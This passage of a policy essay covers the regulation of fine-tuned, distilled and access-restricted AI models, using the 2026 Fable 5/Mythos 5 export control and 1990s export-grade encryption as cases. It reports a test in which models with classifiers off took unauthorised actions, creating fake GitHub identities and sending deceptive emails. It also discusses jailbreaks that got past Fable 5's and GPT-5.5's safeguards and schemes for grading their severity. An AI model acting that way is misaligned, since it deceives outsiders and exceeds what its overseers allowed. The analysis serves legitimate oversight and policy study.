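The evidence for a factor of ten is mixed. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that doesn't mean it is equally capable. Game-playing and similar agents trained with a teacher matched agents trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. In the closest comparison for language models, the best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. If a law applied a factor of ten to every student model, the factor would be too high for many of them.

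### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos also propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used for the original training, either at once or over several rounds.

The figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error (its loss) to its training compute. In the data they use, from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, loss varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute. They therefore look for an improvement of 2%, which is unlikely to be chance. Loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the necessary increase in compute is

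0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning with 1.5 × 10^25 is 16.7% of that, so it would count and bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26, above the threshold. Fine-tuning with 1.2 × 10^25 is only 13.3% and would not count, although simple addition gives 1.02 × 10^26.

The proposal would affect few of the people who fine-tune models. Pistillo and Villalobos note that 15% of a $100 million training run would cost $15 million, which probably only large organisations could afford. In the worked example, the copy's 17% would exceed their 15% limit but not the EU's limit of one third.

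However, 14.4% is the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model's average predictions when it trains on additional general text. Fine-tuning on one subject can greatly improve a model's performance on that subject while barely changing the average. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Their limit is therefore reasonable for detecting a developer that is training a new model under another name, but it would miss almost every restoration described so far. A limit low enough to catch a $50 fine-tuning run would cover almost everyone who adapts a model, so regulators need to identify restored models by testing their capabilities instead.

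### The case against wider coverage

The simplest objection to giving every modified model the original's duties is that there are too many of them. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024, of which over 80,000 were modified versions of Llama. The regulator would be unable to review every modified model, and most of their developers would be unable to afford compliance. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* gave a similar reason for the one-third criterion, saying that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

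This objection is strong against a rule without a lower limit, but weak against New York's original rule, because no small company could have met its conditions. That law applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute in total, including over $5 million on a single frontier model.

Another objection is that such rules would cover harmless models. A company might use a frontier model's outputs to train a student that sorts customer emails. Pistillo and Villalobos's rule would apply the full duties to every student of a covered teacher, including this one, however little it could do. The full duties would also apply even if a developer had carefully removed hazardous subjects from a student. New York's requirement of similar capabilities would have excluded the email sorter, but it would also have excluded weaker students that were still dangerous.

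Student models are also hard to identify in practice. Text written by AI models is now common on the internet, so a developer may train on the outputs of many models without intending to. The Commission leaves public synthetic data out of its count partly because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A rule could reasonably apply only when a developer deliberately collects a particular model's outputs, but it would then depend on the developer's honesty or on the teacher model's usage records.

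These objections mostly apply to the full set of duties. Requiring a developer to name the teacher and report a few test results would add comparatively little to the cost of a $5 million student model, and it would let the regulator quickly dismiss the email sorter.

### ESM3 and the difference between generality and hazard

A model can also escape these laws because it is too specialised. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a model that predicts and designs proteins. Its smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, has public weights. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

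Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgements subjective and have no measurements to support them. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

ESM3 probably falls outside the EU's rules. It works with protein sequences, structures and functions, not human language, so it does not meet the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines also list models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope. The AI Act itself is less clear. One of its recitals (explanatory notes) suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Act's criteria for designating a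 systemic-risk model also mention biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose.

The compute figure is uncertain too. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, trained on 771 billion tokens. By the Commission's rule of thumb, a model of that size would need only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through that data. The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If that is the version it describes, the one that anyone can download is below even the 10^23 criterion, and removing the language condition would not be enough to bring it within scope.

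Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "generality" broadly enough to designate ESM3, and revise the guidelines to include models that perform many tasks within one scientific field. Parliament and the member states could also amend the Act to let the Commission designate hazardous models that aren't general-purpose. That would take longer but address the problem more directly. The EU could add biological models to its export controls as well, though these would not restrict people inside the EU.

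The gap matters for distilled models because narrowing a model can make it look safer. A company could train a student model almost entirely on a general model's answers about virology. The student would do worse than the general model on most tests and might be too narrow to count as general-purpose, yet it could keep the capability that worried regulators.

The American executive order of 2023 required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences if their training used more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. The largest ESM3 model would have exceeded this, as would a harmless protein model of the same size. The threshold would not have applied to the student model trained on written answers about virology, because its data would be text.

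## One model behind different safeguards

An access-restricted variant has the same weights as its original and differs only in its safeguards and permitted users. Claude Fable 5, the public model, is such a variant of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

A regulator can judge such a variant by what its weights can do or by what its users can get out of it. In June 2026 the US government put both models under the same export control for 18 days, then lifted it without publishing its reasons for either decision.

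### What a safety margin costs

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a cybersecurity request. The classifiers therefore withhold only the help that Fable 5 could give and Opus 4.8 can't or won't.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
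|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

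Anthropic offers a second version because of the high-risk category, which includes penetration testing. In this work, a security professional tries to break into a client's systems with the client's permission. A criminal might send the model the same request, so a classifier cannot tell the two apart from the text. Anthropic blocks this work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. With Mythos 5, it checks who the user is instead.

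Anthropic also makes the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the "safety margin". A larger margin catches more harmful requests but can also block many more harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose a model receives a million cybersecurity requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a small margin, the classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the rest. A larger margin raises those figures to 99% and 6%. It stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks almost 40,000 more harmless ones, or about a thousand for each harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile if a single successful attack might shut down a hospital, but not if most of the harmful requests would do only minor damage.

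The margin also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary gets answers only to the harmless requests inside the margin, and needs a better method to get answers to the dangerous ones.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and admitted in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Defenders are among those affected, because they may get help from a weaker model with the flaws they are trying to fix.

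### The export control of June 2026

Anthropic released both models on June 9. Within days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not say why the restrictions were necessary. He did cite laws that allow controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

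The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology within the country as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that the rule can cover employees who use a model only through company software that sends it their requests. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

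Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when the government approved access for a set of American organisations. Mondaq describes a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners". Approving a short list of known organisations was presumably easier than deciding whether the public could safely use Fable 5.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported method. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. The government had initially treated the two versions identically, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American institutions.

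### What each side has shown

The government's case has to be pieced together from press reports. In CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold reports that the government said a trusted partner had found what it called a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 capabilities at the level of Mythos. If that was true, anyone who learned the method could have used capabilities meant only for vetted defenders. Officials who believed it, and did not know how many other people had the method, had a good reason to act before the facts were settled.

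Anthropic disputed this the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and that other public models could find the same flaws. After more testing, it reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

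This marginal-risk argument is fairly good because anyone who has the Amazon report could repeat the tests. But Anthropic is a party to the dispute and had confidentially filed to go public only weeks earlier. Its tests also cover only the examples in the report. They show that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did there, but not how much more a determined attacker could have got from Fable 5 with the same method. Anthropic says the method exposed no capability unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

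Other reports differ on several points:

- Who found the method. Anthropic and CNN name Amazon. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, mentions researchers at Amazon and several other companies.
- Which model they tested. Most accounts say Fable 5, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that another company reported jailbreaking Mythos.
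- Whether it was a jailbreak. Hoefer cites a security researcher who saw the underlying work and calls it defensive research.
- What happened before the order. CNAS reports that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern.
- Whether China was involved. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had used Mythos and might distil it. That report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

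The sequence of events fits the jailbreak explanation better than the distillation one. If officials were worried about distillation, a better classifier against one jailbreak would not have addressed their concern, and it would be hard to explain why they lifted the controls when they did.

The secrecy is a problem whichever account is right. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, can write only that the Commerce Department "reportedly" imposed the controls. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the case revealed an enormous power with no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Other developers therefore cannot tell which failure would take their models off the market or what fix would allow them back.

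### The argument for equal control

Someone who thinks Fable 5 should always face the same controls as Mythos 5 could argue like this:

1. The two have the same weights.
2. Safeguards can fail.
3. When Fable 5's safeguards fail, its user has Mythos 5.

Therefore Fable 5 is only ever one failure away from being the original, and a regulator should treat it as the original now.

The weights are the same, but users of Fable 5 don't have them and can only send requests and read answers. They cannot switch off the classifiers or, unless Anthropic allows it, cheaply fine-tune the refusals away, as people do with open-weight models. In the earlier notation, C*(v, k) for a hosted model includes only what an attacker can achieve through the developer's service. The same model can therefore have a high C* for a thief who has the weights and a low one for a customer.

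Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to CNAS's summary of Fable 5's model card, AISI also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts with some independence. Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak is consistent with this only if AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 was not universal.

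However, these failures were found by highly skilled testers, and most attackers are less capable. Defences can also hold for a long time. CNAS cites a January 2026 result in which more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences, although testers did find narrower ones.

A safeguard failure on the developer's own servers is also temporary. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it can ban an account or retrain a classifier. This protects well against an attack that needs weeks of help from the model, but does little once an attacker has received the one answer they needed.

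The third premise is the weakest. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how much they unblock:

- A minor jailbreak reaches requests inside the safety margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic puts every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in this group.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them, such as most offensive cybersecurity.

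Only a universal jailbreak gives the user something close to Mythos 5, but a narrow one can still be serious if it helps with a step the attacker would otherwise probably fail. In the earlier example of a five-stage attack, help with the hardest stage alone raised the chance of success from about 2% to 33%. A regulator assessing a narrow jailbreak therefore has to consider which steps an attacker would struggle to complete without it.

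The argument succeeds if an attacker with budget k can find a universal jailbreak, or a narrow one that supplies the missing step, and use it before the developer reacts. In other cases, the possibility that the safeguards could fail is a reason for testing, monitoring and a duty to fix what testers find. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt all new releases if applied across the industry. This is plausible if any jailbreak would trigger a recall, since every company's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. A rule limited to severe jailbreaks would be much less disruptive.

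Some people would reject this approach. Hoefer describes a capability-based theory of control, under which a sensitive capability in a model is enough to justify controlling it, whatever else is available. The best argument for this theory is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. That argument is strong for published weights but weaker for a service that the developer can switch off. Hoefer also warns that agencies may come to favour this theory because it is easier to administer. To judge what a model adds, by contrast, officials need deep and current knowledge of what every other model can do.

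### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

If severity should determine the response, developers and governments need a way to measure it. Anthropic has proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Criterion | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
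| Breadth | The method works on one narrow target | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The method works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes specialist knowledge | The method is already public |

In the draft, the scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it.

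The four criteria fit the restoration test well. Capability gain and breadth describe how much hazardous capability comes back, which is C*(v, k). Ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how much effort an attacker needs, which is k. The draft adds the four scores together, so a high restoration effort can offset a large gain. That is reasonable while the effort stays high, but finding a method can suddenly become effortless if somebody posts it online. A severe jailbreak that only one trusted tester knows about should therefore be repaired urgently even if its total score is modest.

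A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated informational, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, because the example assumes no other tool had found it. The same output would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Since the score depends on what other tools can already do, it can fall while the possible harm stays the same.

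CNAS proposes four rival criteria. Three overlap with Anthropic's: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the content it unlocks is, and how widely people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart. It measures whether the jailbreak holds for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out on its own. Depth is a useful addition because real cyberattacks take many steps, and a jailbreak that works only once may not get an attacker through them.

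More importantly, Anthropic's scheme could leave developers to grade failures of their own products, while CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity. If officials had done this before June 12, they could have checked Anthropic's main claim, that weaker models do the same, instead of learning of it afterwards. CNAS would also match the response to the severity: repairing the flaw, requiring users to verify their identity or, at the extreme, cutting off public access. In June the government went almost directly to cutting off access.

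### GPT-6 Astra and tests without classifiers

OpenAI also sells one model at several levels of access. On September 1 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its policy. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that day that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

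OpenAI's arrangement resembles Anthropic's, except that Daybreak may become a middle level of access between the public and the few testers. This could help the professionals whom Fable 5's safety margin now blocks. It would also give more people access under looser safeguards, so vetting would matter more.

Tests without classifiers give some idea of what such safeguards prevent. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that AISI gave Mythos 5 and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, internet access and turned off key cyber classifiers. The models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they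 were not 19 separate incidents.

This result bears more directly on vetted access than on the public versions of these models. A developer vets users to keep out people with bad intentions, but AISI's testers had none and the models still took unauthorised actions. A trustworthy hospital or bank could see the same behaviour from a less restricted model. Controls on the vetted version should therefore include limits on what the model can connect to and a record of what it does, as well as checks on who is using it. The result does not show that the public versions are dangerous, because AISI had switched off key safeguards, and it does not measure how hard a jailbreak is to find.

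### The "covered frontier model"

A week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that created a new category, the "covered frontier model". The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, but not their biological ones, and to set a threshold for the category. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

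This threshold measures a capability directly, unlike the training-compute thresholds in other laws, so a powerful student model could meet it however little compute it took to train. But such tests soon become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Once every new model gets full marks, a test no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one.

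The order does not specify whether officials should test a model with its safeguards on or off. If they test with safeguards off, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must get the same result, but with safeguards on, Mythos 5 might qualify for the category while Fable 5 does not. The order's wording, "capabilities of AI models", fits testing with safeguards off slightly better, but the process is classified, so outsiders cannot check which method officials use.

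Based on what has come out since, reviewers may well be testing models both with and without their safeguards. Nolan reports that officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which suggests that the officials want to see the safeguards. Anthropic has promised the government early access to both its models and their safeguards. CAISI has also examined models with their safeguards removed, according to Hoefer. No public rule sets a consequence for the results of either kind of test.

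Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that do not participate may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen for early access to models.

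The Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after the order, under separate export-control powers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on June 26 at the government's request, and released it widely on July 9, after the administration had reportedly approved. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is now "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

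The administration discussed the finished framework with companies in August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished on October 13. Nolan's sources describe the covered models as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but the last two terms are not clearly defined. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which nobody can recall, and so to cover only models that their developers can still repair or withdraw.

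Later steps dealt with the companies' internal controls. On September 29 six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety policies, audits and outside evaluations, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a light regulatory approach. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These deadlines do not determine how the government will treat two versions of one model.

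### Stolen weights and served access

A regulator can require a developer to protect a model's weights and can limit who may use the model through the developer's servers. These controls address different attackers, so they need different thresholds.

Whoever steals the weights gets the model without the classifiers, the monitoring or the list of approved users. The stolen weights keep any refusals trained into them, but fine-tuning can remove those with little effort. Like publication, the theft cannot be undone. The threshold for protecting weights should therefore depend on what the model can do with every safeguard off. By that test, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 need identical protection, because stealing the weights behind either would give a thief the same model.

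For served access, the regulator should test the version customers use, with its safeguards on, against attackers who have a stated budget for finding jailbreaks. Suppose the danger threshold is 20%, as in the earlier examples, and the original scores 40%. In this example, also with invented figures, the public version scores 5%, the best narrow jailbreak that testers find within the budget raises it to 12%, and a universal jailbreak would raise it to 38%. The weights need full protection because 40% is above the threshold. The public version can have lighter controls as long as nobody gets it above 12% within the budget. If testers then find a universal jailbreak within the budget, the stricter access controls should apply until the developer has fixed it.

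The access threshold can reasonably move like this because the developer can change the service within days. But a repair doesn't recover answers that an attacker has already received or outputs that another company has collected for distillation. A regulator could allow for this by choosing a generous budget k and requiring developers to report serious jailbreaks promptly.

Export law makes it harder to keep the two controls apart. Hoefer points out that it developed around discrete transfers of an identifiable item, such as a machine or a file. Sending weights abroad fits that pattern, but answering a request from abroad doesn't fit it well, because it is unclear whether the export is the weights, the computation or the capability. Lutnick's letter required a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models" to anyone foreign, which treated a conversation with Fable 5 much like a shipment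 of its weights. A licence is a plausible control on the weights, but applying it to conversations meant that Anthropic had to know every user's nationality. Because it couldn't, Americans lost access to Fable 5 as well.

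## Weakened encryption approved for export

Before its export order on Fable 5, the United States had already tried to give foreign customers less of a software product than Americans could have. During the 1990s, US rules made encryption much easier to export if the company first weakened it. The weakened version was known as "export-grade" encryption. This policy is the longest completed experiment with exempting a deliberately weakened product, and researchers have since measured some of its effects on the security of the web.

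### What key length measures

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the possible keys, and on average finds the right one after trying half of them.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a million a second | At a trillion a second |
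|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 20 hours |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years | About 10^19 years |

A home computer in 2004 could test roughly a million keys a second. Searching all 56-bit keys takes 65,536 times as long as searching all 40-bit keys. A machine a million times faster could finish either search in under a day, but would still be far too slow to search all 128-bit keys.

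These figures apply to the ciphers that scramble the message. Web connections also use public-key methods, which let two computers agree on a key without having already shared one. Attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against these methods, so a 512-bit public key, the usual limit for export-grade products, is weak despite its length.

Key length was a convenient threshold because an official could read it from a product's specification and it determined exactly how many keys an attacker had to try. Training compute does not determine exactly what an AI model can do.

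### From munition to mass-market product

Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, had been blocking almost all exports of cryptography under 40-year-old regulations that defined it as a weapon. Strong encryption was on the US Munitions List. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), exporters of items on that list generally needed government approval for each transaction.

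On July 17, 1992, the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on an exception. Companies could get export approval after a review of only 7 or 15 days for programs that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of up to 40 bits. According to the National Research Council, by 1996 officials were generally moving 40-bit products to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, regardless of which cipher the products used.

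The rules then changed in steps:

- In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to Commerce. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they committed to "key recovery", an arrangement that lets the authorities obtain a copy of the key.
- In 1998 the government eased controls on 56-bit products generally and retreated from the key-recovery requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* describes a one-time technical review, after which companies could sell such products everywhere except seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.
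- On December 3, 1998, the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, eased some of their rules but set a new limit of 64 bits for mass-market products, as EE Times' *Vienna agreement loosens some exports* reports.
- In January 2000 the United States largely gave up key length as the dividing line. Under a plan announced the previous September, companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review.
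- In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the simpler mass-market treatment to products above 64 bits, after a 30-day review.

### Who argued for what

The intelligence agencies feared that commercial encryption would cut them off from information they relied on. Law enforcement officials wanted access too, so the Clinton administration promoted key recovery. Both groups found 40-bit products acceptable because the government could break the encryption.

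Software companies wanted to sell stronger products and argued that the rules were losing them market share to foreign competitors who faced no such limits. This was a marginal-risk argument, and it had some merit. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a strong encryption program, had been circulating on the internet since 1991, so a foreign government or criminal who wanted good encryption could already get it. The rules mainly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their software. Since most people do, the rules may still have been very useful to intelligence agencies, but the agencies have published too little for outsiders to judge.

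The companies had limited success in Congress. In 1993, at the software industry's request, Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to relax the controls. According to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the House Intelligence Committee removed it from a larger export bill after heavy lobbying by the NSA.

Cryptographers and civil-liberties advocates objected that 40 bits protected nobody. When the 1992 agreement came out, one critic said it would "promulgate a false sense of security" (Garfinkel, *NSA allows encryption*). In January 1996, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, by seven experts (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection then and at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, had hired the experts,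 and IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) notes that their report was apparently the product of a one-day meeting. But public demonstrations soon supported their view that short keys were weak.

In mid-1995, two independent groups broke 40-bit keys from the export version of the Netscape web browser. *Encryption and U.S. Law* reports that this took many machines and several days. In 1998, enthusiasts working with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for $250,000 that could break a 56-bit key within days. The government relaxed its controls on 56-bit products that same year.

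### Two versions of the same browser

Companies such as Netscape responded to the export rules by making a strong version of their software for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for two versions, which was expensive, and that the government took advantage of this. The government had no power to limit encryption inside the United States, but it hoped to influence what companies sold there by making one kind of product easy to export. A company that wanted only one version had a reason to sell the weak one to everybody.

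Some weakened products also contained the strong encryption. Under a scheme that Netscape called International Step-Up, an export browser switched from 40- or 56-bit encryption to 128-bit when it reached a website with a special certificate. At first only financial institutions could get these certificates, but in 1999 eligibility was extended to online merchants, insurers and health-care organisations. In the terms used for AI models, such a browser was an access-restricted variant, because the strong encryption was already on the customer's computer and the certificate unlocked it. Companies stopped shipping export-grade browsers after the rules changed in January 2000.

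### FREAK and Logjam

A browser and a web server have to agree on a cipher at the start of each secure connection, following a protocol called SSL or, in later versions, TLS. The protocols of the 1990s included weak, export-grade options so that a browser sold abroad could connect to any server. Once those browsers fell out of use, server operators no longer needed the options, but the usual advice was to support every cipher for compatibility, and many left them switched on.

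In March 2015 researchers announced a vulnerability called FREAK, and in May another called Logjam. Both let someone who controlled part of the network between a user and a website make a modern browser fall back on export-grade encryption, if the server still accepted it. FREAK depended on bugs in particular browsers and other software, while Logjam was a flaw in TLS itself. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of breaking a server's export-grade key of the kind involved in FREAK at about $100.

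Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers open to FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did the same for Logjam.

| Servers | FREAK, March 3, 2015 | FREAK, March 10, 2015 | Logjam, at first announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Secure sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
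| All secure websites | 26.3% | 11.8% | – |
| Servers that pass on e-mail (SMTP) | – | – | 14.8% |

A week after the FREAK announcement, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted export-grade encryption. The export rules were never meant to leave Americans with weak encryption, but they were exposed along with everyone else. The problem was worse for e-mail than for the web. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015) used more than 10 billion test connections and found that 15% to 30% of e-mail servers accepted export-grade ciphers.

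These shares measure exposure, and the scans can't show how many users were attacked or lost anything. A FREAK attack also required a vulnerable browser and an attacker in the right place on the network. About 18% of 1.2 million page loads on a test site came from vulnerable browsers, but Adrian warns that this sample is biased and counts some people more than once.

### Does a fixed limit always become too lax?

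The recommendations by Blaze and colleagues give a rough measure of how fast a fixed key length ages. They added 15 bits for 20 years of expected progress in computing, or one bit every 16 months. If the cost of trying keys halves that often, then after t months the cost of breaking an n-bit key is proportional to

2^(n − t/16)

By 2015, a 40-bit key would have been as easy to break as a 23-bit key was in 1992, when the 40-bit limit was agreed. To keep the original level of difficulty, a regulator would have had to raise the limit to about 57 bits.

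A fixed limit loses its meaning as computers improve, and the 40-bit limit on exported encryption became stricter than its purpose required. The government wanted its own agencies to be able to break foreign encryption. With better computers, they could presumably break longer keys, so the government could have raised the limit without losing access. Keeping it at 40 bits gained the agencies little and exposed users to criminals with ordinary computers.

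An AI threshold based on training compute tends to move in the opposite direction, becoming too loose over time. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed FLOP threshold misses more of the dangerous models. But a restoration budget fixed in dollars becomes stricter as computing gets cheaper. A limit on the speed of exported chips also becomes outdated. Regulators therefore need to work out whether each threshold will become looser or stricter, as well as how often to review it.

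Encryption was also the easier case because keys of a given length became easier to break at a fairly predictable rate. Blaze and colleagues could project how many bits a key would need over time and be roughly right. No comparable schedule exists for AI, where one new fine-tuning method could suddenly cut the cost of restoring a weakened model's capabilities.

### Was the export rule to blame for 2015?

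Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the regulations before engineers drafted the third version of SSL, released in 1996. This is hard to dispute, because without the rules nobody would have had a reason to put deliberately weak options into the protocol. He also observes that the strong and weak ciphers each worked correctly alone, and that the danger came from the way software combined them.

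But the rules had not required anyone to keep those options for 15 years after the liberalization, so software makers and server operators share the blame. The share of trusted sites open to FREAK fell from 36.7% to 6.5% in a week, which suggests that removing the weak options was easy once people had a reason. Progress then slowed, and 1.8% of trusted sites still accepted the weak options in March 2016.

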